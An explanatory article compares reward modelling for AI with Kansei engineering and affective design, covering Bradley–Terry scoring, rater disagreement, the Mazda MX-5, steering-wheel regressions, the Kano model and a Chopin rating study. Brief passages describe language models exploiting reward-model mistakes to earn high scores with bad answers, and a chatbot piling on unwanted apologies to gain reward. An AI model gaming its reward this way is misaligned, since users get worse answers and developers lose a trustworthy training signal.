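# Using affective design research to model subjective and varied preferences in reward models

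## What reward models learn and how designers measure feelings

A reward model learns from human judgements to score the outputs of an AI system. Developers use the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot, or to choose the best of several outputs. The people who supply the judgements, called raters, usually see two outputs and pick one. The finished reward model usually gives each output a single number.

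Since the 1970s, designers of cars, clothes and household goods have studied which shapes, colours and materials make a product feel sporty, elegant or cheap. The best-known family of methods, Kansei engineering, comes from Japan and relies mostly on rating scales between two opposed adjectives. Like reward modelling, this work turns subjective impressions into numbers that someone can act on. Very little published work connects the two fields, so most of what reward modelling could take from design research still has to be inferred.

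### Learning a score from choices

Before a reward model is used, a language model has already learned to predict text and to imitate answers that people wrote. Developers train it further because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, politeness, tone and creativity are hard to pin down in one "correct" answer, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So raters compare answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. Reinforcement learning then has the language model try out answers and shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, because a language model trained heavily to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

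Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on these methods, gives an example with no right answer. The prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and two chatbots each write one. Poem A, in neat couplets, has a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. Poem B is looser, and its fish has a three-second memory that makes every lap feel new. If a rater picks A, the training data will contain the prompt, both poems and the choice of A, but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the rhymes or the cheerful ending, or may have just read A first.

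The reward model itself is often a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with a small component that outputs one number. It scores each poem separately. Call the scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts them into the probability of a choice:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If the current scores are 1.2 for poem A and 0.4 for poem B, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. The reward model expects a rater to choose A 69% of the time. Training compares that expectation with what the rater did, using a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

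loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

A choice of A gives a loss of 0.37, and a choice of B gives 1.17. Each choice also pushes the two scores apart or together, with a force equal to the probability the reward model gave to the other outcome. A choice of A widens the gap with a force of 0.31, and a choice of B narrows it with a force of 0.69. If 69 raters in 100 choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. With enough judgements of one pair, the gap settles where the predicted probability of A matches the share of raters who chose A.

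Now add 100 to both scores. Poem A has 101.2, poem B has 100.4, the difference is still 0.8 and the probability is still 0.69. For any constant c,

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B),

so no amount of data can favour one value of c over another. Liu and colleagues draw the practical lesson that developers must either fix the level by convention or read the scores only as comparisons. Raters also compare answers to the same prompt, so c could differ from prompt to prompt without any effect on the loss. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no zero point. It cannot show whether the two goldfish poems are both delightful or both dreadful, only that one tends to beat the other. The size of the unit does carry information: doubling both scores would widen the gap to 1.6 and raise the predicted share for A to 83%.

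### How developers use the scores now

The simplest use of a reward model is to pick the best output. *LexReward* (2026), a study of legal language models, collects five candidate answers from different models and keeps the one with the highest score. Besides training, other uses include filtering and automated evaluation (Oprea and Bâra, *Preference learning in shades of gray*, 2026).

Training methods are changing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it checks easily verified tasks with rules or test cases. For everything else, it has replaced the conventional reward model with the language model itself, which judges answers using rubrics (written lists of criteria) and needs only a small set of human annotations. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still learns from a reward model based on human preference data, but this reward model reasons in text about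 the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring each for helpfulness and ranking them. An earlier Nvidia report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), explains that the company chose such "generative" reward models because they generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, which makes it harder for a language model to get high scores with bad answers.

A rubric splits quality into named criteria, but the common practice that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes has a language model assess each criterion and then combines the results into one reward. Human data still mostly consist of choices. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on preferences uses pairwise comparisons, reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps any ratings separately.

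### Scales between opposed adjectives

Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum introduced the semantic differential in the 1950s, as *COVID-19 and lockdown schooling* recounts, to measure attitudes towards almost any object or idea with the same set of adjectives. The rater sees an item and marks a position between two opposites. For a car dashboard, one line of the questionnaire might look like this:

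| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| extremely modern | quite modern | slightly modern | neither, or both equally | slightly traditional | quite traditional | extremely traditional |

The wording of the seven points follows *Nocturnal exposure to a preferred ambient scent does not affect dream emotionality*, in which people rated smells on 17 such pairs, including good–bad, harsh–mild and relaxing–stimulating. A rater who marks 2 has called the dashboard quite modern without comparing it to another dashboard. The scale has a labelled middle, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks. However, the step from "slightly" to "quite" may not be as wide as the step from "quite" to "extremely", and two raters may not use "quite" in the same way.

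Researchers often collect ratings on dozens of scales, then reduce them to a few dimensions with factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds scales on which ratings rise and fall together. These dimensions form a semantic space. *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* reports that this typically yields three factors, which together account for about half the variation in the ratings: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (calm or chaotic). Evaluation accounts for the largest share.

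Kansei engineering put such scales to industrial use. Mitsuo Nagamachi of Hiroshima University founded it in the early 1970s, according to *A hybrid color emotional experience approach*, and its practitioners look for the design features that go with each rated impression. Lévy (2013), in *Beyond Kansei Engineering*, traces the name to the president of Mazda, who used it at Michigan University in 1986. The word *kansei* is much older. It appears as a virtue of poetry in a Japanese book that probably dates from 1687. Amane Nishi chose it in 1878 to translate "sensibility", the faculty of feeling, and a translator of Kant used it in 1930 for *Sinnlichkeit*, the capacity for perception and intuition. Modern researchers disagree about whether kansei is a process or a result. Akira Harada's project collected definitions from sixty of them and concluded that kansei is a process in the brain that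 builds an intuitive reaction to a stimulus, whereas Nagamachi described it as the impression that a person gets from an object or situation through all the senses. Lévy argues that the engineers didn't need to settle the question, because they linked the impressions that people *express* to details of design and never measured kansei itself.

Reward modelling has a similar gap between what researchers want to know and what they record. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that a choice is not the same as a preference. Whether a person ticks a scale or clicks on one of two poems, the researcher records behaviour and has to infer the experience behind it.

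### Describing, feeling and preferring

Someone can describe a car as very sporty, feel nervous in it and still prefer it to a more sensible one. A researcher can ask about the description, the feeling or the preference with either a rating or a choice.

| What the rater reports | Asked as a rating | Asked as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How sporty is this car? | Which car is sportier? |
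| Feeling | How excited does this car make you feel? | Which car excites you more? |
| Preference | How much do you like this car? | Which car would you rather have? |

In product research, people mostly use adjective scales to rate how they would describe a product, such as how sporty it is, whereas standard reward models are trained on choices that show which option people prefer. The two methods differ in both the response format and the question, so someone comparing them could easily attribute an effect to the rating format when it comes from asking about sportiness instead of liking.

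Some design instruments deliberately separate different kinds of report. *A Semi-Automated Usability Evaluation Framework for Interactive Image Segmentation Systems* uses AttrakDiff, a questionnaire for rating interactive systems on 28 adjective pairs. It separates perceived qualities, such as usability, from overall attractiveness. *Visual psychological performance of different flattened bamboo boards* sorts 30 adjective pairs into sensory, affective and evaluative groups and keeps two from each. *Generative-augmented multimodal neuroaffective decoding for product evaluation* treats attractiveness, innovativeness and friendliness as separate impressions of a cockpit, on the grounds that a novel design can look innovative to people who don't like it.

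A single word can both describe and evaluate. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both describe a person who spends little, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. *Gender stereotypes in leadership* explains how Dean Peabody's method separates description from evaluation by combining two scales, extravagant–thrifty and stingy–generous. The sum of the two ratings measures evaluation, and the first rating minus the second measures description. If each scale runs from −3 to +3, with thrifty and generous at the positive ends, a rater who calls someone quite thrifty (+2) and quite stingy (−2) gives a sum of 0 and a difference of 4. This rater thinks the person spends little and passes no judgement on it. A rater who answers quite thrifty (+2) and quite generous (+2) gives a sum of 4 and a difference of 0, which shows approval but doesn't clearly describe the person's spending.

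Few product studies take that precaution, and a buyer who likes a chair may call it "simple" while one who dislikes it calls it "plain". Most adjective ratings therefore partly reflect how much people like the product. This effect may be stronger in general-purpose scales. *Observer Bias* reports that researchers eventually noticed that Osgood's factors were predominantly evaluative. The claim that adjective scales measure description holds best for words that people chose for one type of product.

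Oprea and Bâra point out that a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity but leave only a single label, from which a reward model may learn a shortcut such as favoring longer answers. They therefore added four explicit measurements of each answer to their models' inputs: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how close its meaning was to the prompt. They tried this with ten language models on a public set of human choices from the AI company Anthropic, using a measure on which guessing earns 0.5 and perfect separation of chosen from rejected answers earns 1. The models scored below 0.74 on text alone, and the best reached 0.84 with the added measurements. The measurements evidently help to predict preferences, but the experiment can't show whether the raters had those four qualities in mind.

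### Three reasons for a split vote

A gap of 0.8 between the goldfish poems fits a pool of 100 judgements in which 69 favour A. Random error could produce this split if every rater leans mildly towards A and picks it about 69 times in 100, with lapses of attention deciding the rest. Heterogeneity, a stable difference between people, could produce it if 69 of the raters would always pick A and the other 31 would always pick B because they dislike neat couplets. The split could also come from context, if the same people choose A for a child's birthday card and B for a magazine.

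The Bradley–Terry model fits the three pools equally well. To tell the pools apart, a researcher has to show the same pair to the same rater more than once and record who the rater was and what the poem was for.

One common fix accounts for differences in raters' reliability but not in their tastes. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a reliability, β, and multiply the score difference by it. For the goldfish poems, a careful rater with β = 2 would choose A 83% of the time and a careless one with β = 0.5 about 60% of the time. But no positive β would make any rater prefer poem B, and a negative β would do so only by reversing that rater's preferences on all other pairs too. People with different tastes therefore need different scores. Liu and colleagues add that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others, and they point to personalised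 reward models, whose score depends on the person as well as the output.

Oprea and Bâra list differences in taste, such as a liking for detailed explanations, among the sources of noise in training data. Liu and colleagues say that for some datasets variation between users is "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance". Their description is better when the differences are stable. More judgements will average out random error, but if 31 raters in 100 truly prefer poem B, a million more judgements will only confirm it. Extra data also won't remove a dependence on context if it all comes from the same situation. Lambert lists several ways preferences depend on context: they drift during and after labelling, and they shift with how the comparison is framed.

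*Observer Bias* stresses that people attach different meanings to the same words, even within a culture. This complicates adjective scales, because two people who disagree about how sporty a car is may see the car differently, or they may see it alike and mean different things by "sporty".

Anyone building a reward model to handle taste must therefore decide what it should represent and how to ask raters about it. The model could represent a single overall score or several separate qualities, and the designer must also decide whose preferences it represents. Liu and colleagues list four possible targets: an average over everyone, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, and a compromise that holds up under disagreement. They consider choosing among these harder than fitting the model. There are also different ways to ask raters to compare two answers. Lambert shows a five-point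 scale that lets raters call the answers about the same, and an eight-point scale, from the early work on Anthropic's Claude, that forces them to lean one way. The way of asking also limits what the model can learn. If raters can say only which goldfish poem is better, the model cannot learn that they disliked both.

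## From adjectives to design features: the Mazda MX-5 and a study of steering wheels

A standard reward model learns which answers people prefer but not why. Kansei engineers begin with possible reasons, so that a designer who wants a more elegant-looking watch can look up which shape or colour helps.

### The steps of a study

Simon Schütte of Linköping University set out the usual order of steps in Kansei engineering in 2002 and refined it with Nagamachi. *Statistical Methods in Kansei Engineering* (Marco-Almagro and Tort-Martorell, 2011) illustrates the steps with wristwatches.

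The researchers first choose a type of product and the people who will use it, such as analogue watches for middle-aged women. They keep the choice narrow because each type of product evokes its own feelings (Lokman, 2009, *Emotional User Experience in Web Design*). Next they collect words for those feelings from advertisements, manuals, magazines and experts. They usually find between 100 and 1,000, too many for anyone to rate, so they group words with similar meanings and keep one or a few from each group. Some sort the words by hand and others use cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar items. Valentino (2017) gathered 164 words for the exteriors of passenger cars and sorted them into 12 groups. The words the researchers keep are called Kansei words, and for the watches they might include "modern", "elegant" and "comfortable". Later statistical analysis can't recover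 a quality that the researchers drop at this stage.

The researchers then list the design features that they can change and that might affect the impressions. If the watch face can be white or brown, and rectangular or round, four watches cover every combination. Choosing samples this way is called spanning the space of properties, and it lets the researchers separate the effect of colour from that of shape.

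Each participant rates every watch on every Kansei word, normally on a five- or seven-point scale. Lokman recommends using real products that people can touch, or photographs or miniatures for things as large as houses. The researchers then use regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers each rating. They might find that people see rectangular watches as more elegant.

The last step is to test the results. In the procedure Marco-Almagro and Tort-Martorell describe, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which ratings vary, to see which words people use in similar ways. The analysis can suggest confirmatory experiments, but it tests the words more than the predictions. A stricter test would be to predict how people will rate a new watch before anyone has rated it. If the predictions fail, the researchers have to revise their words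 or their list of features.

A later project shows why a company would go to this trouble. Customers of a multinational firm complained that its electrical enclosures, the cabinets that house electrical equipment, were not robust. Measurements showed that they were, yet some customers preferred competitors' cabinets because they wrongly believed those were more robust. *Application of Kansei Engineering to Design an Industrial Enclosure* (Marco-Almagro and Tort-Martorell, 2014) reports that several members of a focus group found one of three cabinets very beautiful but couldn't explain why. The researchers therefore built 16 prototypes that differed in eight features and had customers rate each one on 11 words. Each person gave 176 ratings in a little under an hour. Choosing between two cabinets would not have shown whether robustness influenced a customer's preference.

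### Mazda's sports car

The best-known product of Kansei engineering is the Mazda MX-5, a small two-seater sold in America as the Miata. *Kansei Engineering and its Applications in Automotive Design* (Nagamachi, 1999) presents it as a typical example of a car that Mazda developed with the method. Mazda used what *Kansei Engineering and Its Applications* (Nagamachi, 1996) calls Type I, or category classification. In this version, a team divides one broad concept into narrower ones until it reaches details that an engineer can specify.

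In Nagamachi's account, Mazda's chief executive decided to make a sports car for young drivers. One team sat beside drivers and filmed how they operated their cars. Another stood at an intersection and filmed how young people manoeuvred. The teams studied the pictures frame by frame, and whenever something gave them an idea, they wrote a single keyword on a card. They sorted the resulting 600 or so cards by meaning into about 20 groups, averaging 30 cards each, and arranged the groups in a tree.

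The top of the tree was "Human Machine Unity", which Lévy explains with Nagamachi's description that the driver feels the car could be part of his or her body. Mazda uses an older Japanese image, *Jinba-ittai*, or horse and rider as one. Mazda writes that the team studied how it felt to drive a prototype, identified values such as unity, driveability and directness, and applied them to everything from the gearshift to the car's behaviour under braking. Some of the engineering choices show how such a tree can lead to something an engineer can specify, such as the bonnet's material. To feel at one with the car, a driver needs accurate steering. A lower centre of gravity makes steering more accurate, and, according to Mazda, an aluminium bonnet lowers the centre of gravity.

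The teams watched what drivers did and used their own judgement to connect a keyword to a concept and a concept to a part. In this account, they used no rating scales or regression, so the most famous success of Kansei engineering is weak evidence for the statistical methods that most later studies use.

Mazda's publications document the concept and the dates. *Exciting unofficial project* dates the start of work on the MX-5 to February 1986, when an employee volunteered to lead it, and the first cars appeared in 1989. In *Vehicle Development through "Kansei" Engineering*, Takao and Toshihiko (2003) describe how the engineers defined the oneness of horse and rider and applied it in their drawings, and they include messages from the project's leader. Their stated aim is to inspire other engineers, so the paper is not an independent assessment.

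The camcorders, the 600 cards and the 20 groups come from Nagamachi's account. Mazda's history of the project mentions none of them. According to that history, the company had approved the car as a pilot project with a fifty-fifty chance of success, and most of the team had to fit it in around other work. They shared a warehouse office with bad lighting and faulty air-conditioning. They were car enthusiasts building a car they wanted to drive themselves, and they spent their days debating the engine's position, the weight balance and the type of suspension.

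Both accounts could be true. A chief executive can back a project that an employee volunteers to lead, and engineers who film young drivers can also consult their own taste. But one account comes from the method's founder and the other from the company that sells the car. We cannot tell from either how the car would have differed without the cards.

### Turning ratings into weights

Jindo and Hirasago (1997) applied Kansei engineering to car interiors in *Application Studies to Car Interior of Kansei Engineering*. The steering wheel is a convenient part on which to show how the statistical methods work. A researcher describes each wheel by several design items, divides each item into categories, and regresses adjective ratings on them. An item is a feature, such as the number of spokes, and a category is one of its possible values, such as three spokes. (The word has a different meaning in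 "category classification".)

The technique is called quantification theory type I. The Japanese statistician Chikio Hayashi created it in the 1950s, and it is ordinary linear regression applied to features that come in kinds, such as shapes and materials. Lokman gives the formula:

Y<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j=1…R</sub> Σ<sub>k=1…C<sub>j</sub></sub> β<sub>jk</sub> X<sub>i(jk)</sub>

Here Y<sub>i</sub> is the rating of sample i on one Kansei word, R is the number of items, and C<sub>j</sub> is the number of categories in item j. X<sub>i(jk)</sub> equals 1 if sample i has category k of item j, and 0 otherwise. Each wheel has one category per item (one number of spokes, for example), so the other terms are zero and the predicted rating is the sum of one weight from each item. The researcher estimates the weights β<sub>jk</sub> by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors.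 Each Kansei word needs its own regression, because a feature that makes a wheel look sportier may make it look less elegant.

In an invented example, people rate four steering wheels from 1 (not at all sporty) to 7 (very sporty), and the researcher averages their ratings.

| Wheel | Spokes | Rim | Average rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | three | thick | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| B | three | thin | 4.4 | 4.6 |
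| C | four | thick | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| D | four | thin | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The overall average is 4.4. The three-spoke wheels average 5.2, which is 0.8 above it, and the four-spoke wheels average 3.6, which is 0.8 below. Thick rims average 5.0 and thin ones 3.8, so their weights are +0.6 and −0.6. To predict the rating of wheel A, the researcher adds 4.4, 0.8 and 0.6 and gets 5.8.

The formula alone does not determine a unique set of weights. Adding 1 to both spoke weights and subtracting 1 from both rim weights would leave every prediction unchanged, just as adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Researchers commonly choose one set by making the weights within each item average zero and adding the overall mean, as above. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the predictions have a fixed level because the ratings do, so we can tell that Wheel D's 3.0 lies on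 the unsporty side of the scale's midpoint.

Researchers compare the importance of items by the range of each item's weights. In the example, changing the spokes moves the rating by 1.6 and changing the rim moves it by 1.2. However, this ranking holds only for the values in the study. If the samples had included an even thicker rim, the rim might have ranked above the spokes.

### What the weights can hide

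Suppose the researcher had bought only wheels A and D. Their ratings differ by 2.8, and the wheels differ in both spokes and rim. A regression could attribute the whole 2.8 to the spokes, all of it to the rim, or any split between the two, and still fit the ratings perfectly. A designer who wanted three spokes and a thin rim would get very different advice depending on which solution was used. Products on sale often pose this problem because manufacturers put sporty spokes and sporty rims on the same cars.

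The enclosure project avoided it with an orthogonal design, in which the researchers arrange the combinations so that each feature varies independently of the others. If each of the eight features had two possible values, covering every combination would have taken 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, prototypes. Marco-Almagro and Tort-Martorell used 16, which is too few to estimate how all 28 pairs of features act in combination.

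The same reasoning applies to reward models, although the design researchers do not discuss them here. If the longer answers in a set of training data are usually also the more accurate ones, the data provide little basis for separating a preference for length from a preference for accuracy. As with the enclosures, a developer could deliberately produce short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones. Collecting more answers with the same pattern would help less, just as buying another hundred copies of wheels A and D would not separate the effect of spokes from that of rims.

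Even a well-chosen set of samples may be too small. If a researcher describes steering wheels by 10 items with three categories each, a regression has to estimate the overall level and 30 − 10 = 20 differences between categories. With 21 unknowns, it needs at least 21 different wheels, and more to check the fit. *Investigating vehicle interior designs using models that evaluate user sensory experience* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied the same technique to 27 vehicles with 12 items and 40 categories, using ratings of eight Kansei words by 60 people. A single regression on all 40 categories would have 40 − 12 + 1 = 29 unknowns, two more than the number of vehicles, so many sets of weights would fit equally well unless the researchers split up the items or added some constraint. Recruiting 6,000 people instead of 60 would make the average ratings more precise but wouldn't add new combinations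 of features.

The formula also adds up the features' effects as though each were independent of the others. In the invented example, a thick rim raises the rating by 1.6 on a three-spoke wheel and by 0.8 on a four-spoke one. The regression estimates 1.2 for both, so its predicted rating for every wheel is off by 0.2. The error is small here, but it could be large where features clash, as when two colours look good separately but terrible together.

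Simply adding up the effects of separate design elements fits poorly with the founder's own description of kansei. Nagamachi and Lokman's *Innovations of Kansei Engineering* compares the impression of a product to a whole with indistinct boundaries rather than a mosaic, yet its procedure begins by breaking the design into separate elements. In its example of a dress, the collar, buttons, pockets and skirt each give their own impression and also affect the impression of the whole. Researchers can add terms for particular combinations of elements or use more flexible methods such as neural networks, but both options usually require more samples, which are already scarce.

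Averaging over people can also hide opposite tastes. In the example, a thick rim adds 1.2 points to the average rating. It could add about that much for everyone, or it could add 3.4 points for half the raters and take away 1.0 for the other half, who think it looks clumsy. If tastes were split this way, a designer who followed the average would fit a rim that made the car seem less sporty to half its buyers. In their work on the enclosures, Marco-Almagro and Tort-Martorell mention a better regression, mixed-effects ordinal logistic regression. It treats the points of the scale as ordered without assuming equal steps between them, and it can allow for people who give high marks to everything. To capture opposite tastes, the weights themselves must also differ between people, so some researchers analyse each rater separately.

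All of these problems also occur outside design, and statisticians know them. Marco-Almagro and Tort-Martorell complain that the people who carry out Kansei studies are rarely statisticians and sometimes apply the techniques wrongly.

### When more of a quality stops helping

Even with perfect weights, a designer would know only how to make a steering wheel look sportier, not whether buyers want it sportier. Even if some of a quality is good, more may not be better, and each addition may not be worth as much as the last.

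Nagamachi and Lokman reject the second half of that assumption. They use the Weber–Fechner law from the psychology of perception, K = C log S, where S is the strength of a stimulus, K the strength of the feeling and C a constant. Under this law, going from 10 units of stimulus to 20 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. Manufacturers therefore have to spend more on each new model to impress buyers as much as the last one did. But K never falls as S increases, so a stronger stimulus is still always better.

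The Kano model, which the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano developed in the early 1980s, is a more thorough response. It divides product features by how their presence and absence affect satisfaction. A researcher asks each person how they would feel if the product had a feature, and how they would feel if it didn't. The standard answers are that they would like it, expect it, feel neutral about it, put up with it or dislike it. The table shows typical pairs of answers, with illustrative examples from cars.

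| Type of quality | If the car has it | If the car lacks it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-be | expects it | dislikes it | reliable brakes |
| One-dimensional | likes it | dislikes it | low fuel consumption |
| Attractive | likes it | neutral | an unexpected heated steering wheel |
| Indifferent | neutral | neutral | a logo under the bonnet |
| Reverse | dislikes it | likes it | a loud exhaust, for someone who wants quiet |

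Only one-dimensional qualities fit the assumption that satisfaction rises steadily with performance. Reliable brakes are a must-be quality, so drivers would be very dissatisfied without them but gain little satisfaction from extra reliability. An attractive quality pleases drivers who have it, but those who have never had it don't miss it. A heated steering wheel may change from attractive to must-be after a driver has used one for a few winters and come to expect it. The types also depend on the person, because a loud exhaust can put off one buyer and persuade another to buy the car.

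Design researchers have linked Kano's model to Kansei engineering. *Kansei/affective engineering design* (Dahlgaard, Schütte and colleagues, 2008) presents Kansei engineering as a way to create attractive quality in particular. *Interactive Design of Car Steering Wheel Touch Screen Interface*, by He and Wang, uses Kano's model to study what drivers need from touch controls on the wheel.

The two questions suit a feature that a car either has or lacks. Sportiness comes in degrees, and someone may like a fairly sporty wheel but find a very sporty one silly. To find this out, a researcher has to ask people separately how sporty each wheel looks and how much they like it, then check whether liking peaks at a middle level of sportiness. The same check would make sense for reward models that add up scores for separate qualities. If politeness always has a positive weight, a chatbot can keep earning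 reward by adding apologies after users are tired of them.

### Did the method sell the products?

Supporters of Kansei engineering often cite sales. Nagamachi and Lokman report that Sharp's share of the market for video recorders rose from a few per cent to 20% with the ViewCam, a camcorder with a liquid-crystal screen, after the company had analysed what people enjoy about shooting and watching video. They also describe Asahi, a Japanese brewer whose market share had sunk to 8.9%. Its developers sensed that drinkers wanted a beer that was both robust and crisp, confirmed this with a survey of 5,000 people, and found a way to combine the two tastes in Super Dry.

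Asahi's employees also spent weekends buying up the old beer from vending machines in the cities, so that the new beer would reach customers sooner. The company launched a nationwide campaign at the same time. Nagamachi and Lokman use the story to show that a product and its marketing have to work together, and they are probably right. So we can't tell from the sales figures how much the survey contributed.

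Their example of a failure is the home bread machine, which appealed to people's taste for good food and sold very well at first in Japan, until sales stopped. The companies concluded that buyers disliked the unattractive boxes of flour that electrical shops sold alongside the machines. *Emotional Design* (Zhou, Ji and Jiao, 2020) describes a related problem, that people may judge a product favourably on its own and then not use it because it doesn't go with things they already have. A company cannot detect this mismatch by having participants rate the product by itself in a neutral room.

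Lévy regards the method as successful and lists companies in cars, textiles, food, electronics and cosmetics that have used it. Widespread use suggests that managers found it helpful. But successes are more likely to be reported, and a list of them leaves out the companies that used Kansei engineering and failed, and those that succeeded without it. Better evidence would come from designing some products with the method and similar ones without it, then comparing their sales. Nagamachi and Lokman themselves limit the method's role. Their rule of thumb is that an excellent product matches consumers' existing kansei by 60 to 70%, which a study can analyse, and that the rest has to come from the creativity of designers and developers.

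The narrower claim that changing a feature changes an impression is much easier to test. The makers of the electrical enclosures could build a cabinet that the regression predicts will look robust, then ask customers who were not in the study how robust it looks.

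## Individual differences in ratings of music, packaging and juice

In the steering-wheel example, the average hid the raters who thought a thick rim looked clumsy. An average can also hide a feature's effect altogether. Suppose 20 people rate two milk cartons from 1 (not at all elegant) to 7 (very elegant), and the cartons are identical except that one has a floral pattern.

| Raters | Plain carton | Floral carton | Effect of the pattern |
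|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (10 people) | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Group 2 (10 people) | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| All 20 people | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The pattern changed everyone's rating by two points, up or down, but a regression on the averages gives it a weight of zero. A designer might conclude from the regression that nobody notices the pattern.

People's ratings can differ because they use the scale differently, understand the word differently, or give a quality different weight when deciding what they like. Some people mark everything between 3 and 5, while others go from 1 to 7. This shifts or stretches ratings but doesn't reverse their order, so it can't explain the reversed order in the table. Different understandings of the word could explain it, if one group takes "elegant" to mean ornate and the other takes it to mean restrained. The weight people give to elegance can't explain it, because people were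 asked how elegant something was, not how much they liked it.

### What 38 students heard in Chopin

In *Three-Mode Models and Individual Differences in Semantic Differential Data*, Murakami and Kroonenberg (2003) looked for individual differences in how 38 Japanese university students who knew classical music rated Chopin's 24 piano preludes. Each student sat in a soundproof room, listened to the preludes in Chopin's order and rated each one on 20 adjective scales as soon as it ended. The researchers expected fairly objective answers on 18 of the scales, such as slow–fast and bright–dark, and personal opinions on the other two, unattractive–attractive and uninteresting–interesting.

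The 38 students each rated 24 preludes on 20 scales, giving 18,240 ratings. These form a block of numbers with a row for each prelude, a column for each scale and a layer for each student. Researchers usually average over the students, which reduces the block to one table. They can instead use three-mode factor analysis, which the psychologist Ledyard Tucker developed in the 1960s, to look for patterns across preludes, scales and students at once.

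First, the researchers subtracted each student's average on each scale. A student who found every prelude rather loud therefore no longer differed from the others for that reason. They did not equalise the spread of the students' ratings, so someone who used the whole scale still differed from someone who stayed near the middle. They then fitted this model:

z<sub>ijk</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> Σ<sub>q</sub> Σ<sub>r</sub> g<sub>pqr</sub> a<sub>ip</sub> b<sub>jq</sub> c<sub>kr</sub> + e<sub>ijk</sub>

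Here z<sub>ijk</sub> is student k's adjusted rating of prelude i on scale j. The model describes each prelude by a few scores (a), each scale by a few loadings (b) and each student by a few scores (c). The weight g determines how much each combination of these contributes to the rating, and e is the part of the rating the model doesn't explain.

Suppose a lively prelude scores 2 on a dimension from slow and minor to fast and major, the attractiveness scale has a loading of 0.5 on liking, and the weight g is 1. A listener who scores +1 on the taste for lively music should rate the prelude 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 point above their own average. A listener who scores −1 should rate it 1 point below theirs, even if every other number in the model is the same for both listeners.

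The researchers chose two dimensions for the preludes, three for the scales and two for the students. One prelude dimension contrasted fast pieces in minor keys with slow pieces in major keys, and the other contrasted fast major pieces with slow minor ones. The researchers named the three sets of scales soothing–agitating, cheerful–mournful and dislike–like.

All 38 students had positive scores on the first student dimension, which the researchers called "consensus". It linked the fast minor preludes with agitation and the slow minor ones with mourning, and students differed only in how strongly they expressed these links. Their scores correlated at 0.89 with the overall variation in their ratings, so they mostly reflect how much of the scale each student used. The consensus also makes musical sense, even for Prelude No. 9, which students judged gloomy and heavy although it is in E major.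 The researchers point out that it shifts to the minor in its fifth bar.

The second student dimension, "contrast", mostly reflected differences in liking, with some students preferring fast pieces in major keys and others preferring slow pieces in minor keys. A much smaller part of it reflected differences in how cheerful or mournful the students found some of the preludes. The students therefore mostly agreed about what the music was like, even though they disagreed about whether they liked it.

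Students disagreed widely about how much they liked the preludes, and the model explained little of this disagreement. Differences between the preludes accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings on the slow–fast scale, but only 10% for attractiveness and 7% for interest. Because each student rated each prelude only once, much of the remaining variation could be either stable taste or random error. The full model explained about 43% of the variation across all the ratings, but only about 14% for attractiveness and 13% for interest.

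One common criterion favoured a simpler model, which had no contrast dimension and explained 41%. The researchers chose the larger model to study individual differences. When they repeated the analysis on 100 resampled datasets, the two preference scales remained clearly separate from the others. This is stronger evidence for the distinction between describing and liking than for any particular account of the students' tastes.

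The students' tastes look more like a continuum than a split into two equal groups. Their scores on the contrast dimension range from −0.44 to 0.37, and 14 of the 38 lie within 0.07 of zero. Half the students had negative scores, but Murakami and Kroonenberg explain that the mathematics forces about half the scores to be negative, because the student dimensions must be independent of each other and everyone scores positively on the first.

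A study of piano music can't show whether ratings of chatbot answers behave in the same way. If they did, a reward model could use one shared description of each answer and predict only the liking separately for each rater. Some personalised reward models describe each rater with a few numbers, much like the students' scores here. But every student in the Chopin study rated every prelude on every scale, an advantage few preference datasets have.

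### Sorting people into groups

A manufacturer can make a few versions of a carton but not one for every buyer, so Kansei researchers have often sorted people into groups. In *Analysis of Individual Differences in Kansei Evaluation Data Based on Cluster Analysis*, Ishihara, Ishihara and Nagamachi (1999) built a cluster tree from each person's ratings of milk cartons, with similar ratings on nearby branches. They then grouped people whose trees were similar. Two people can therefore be in the same group even if one gives higher marks, as long as their ratings have a similar structure.

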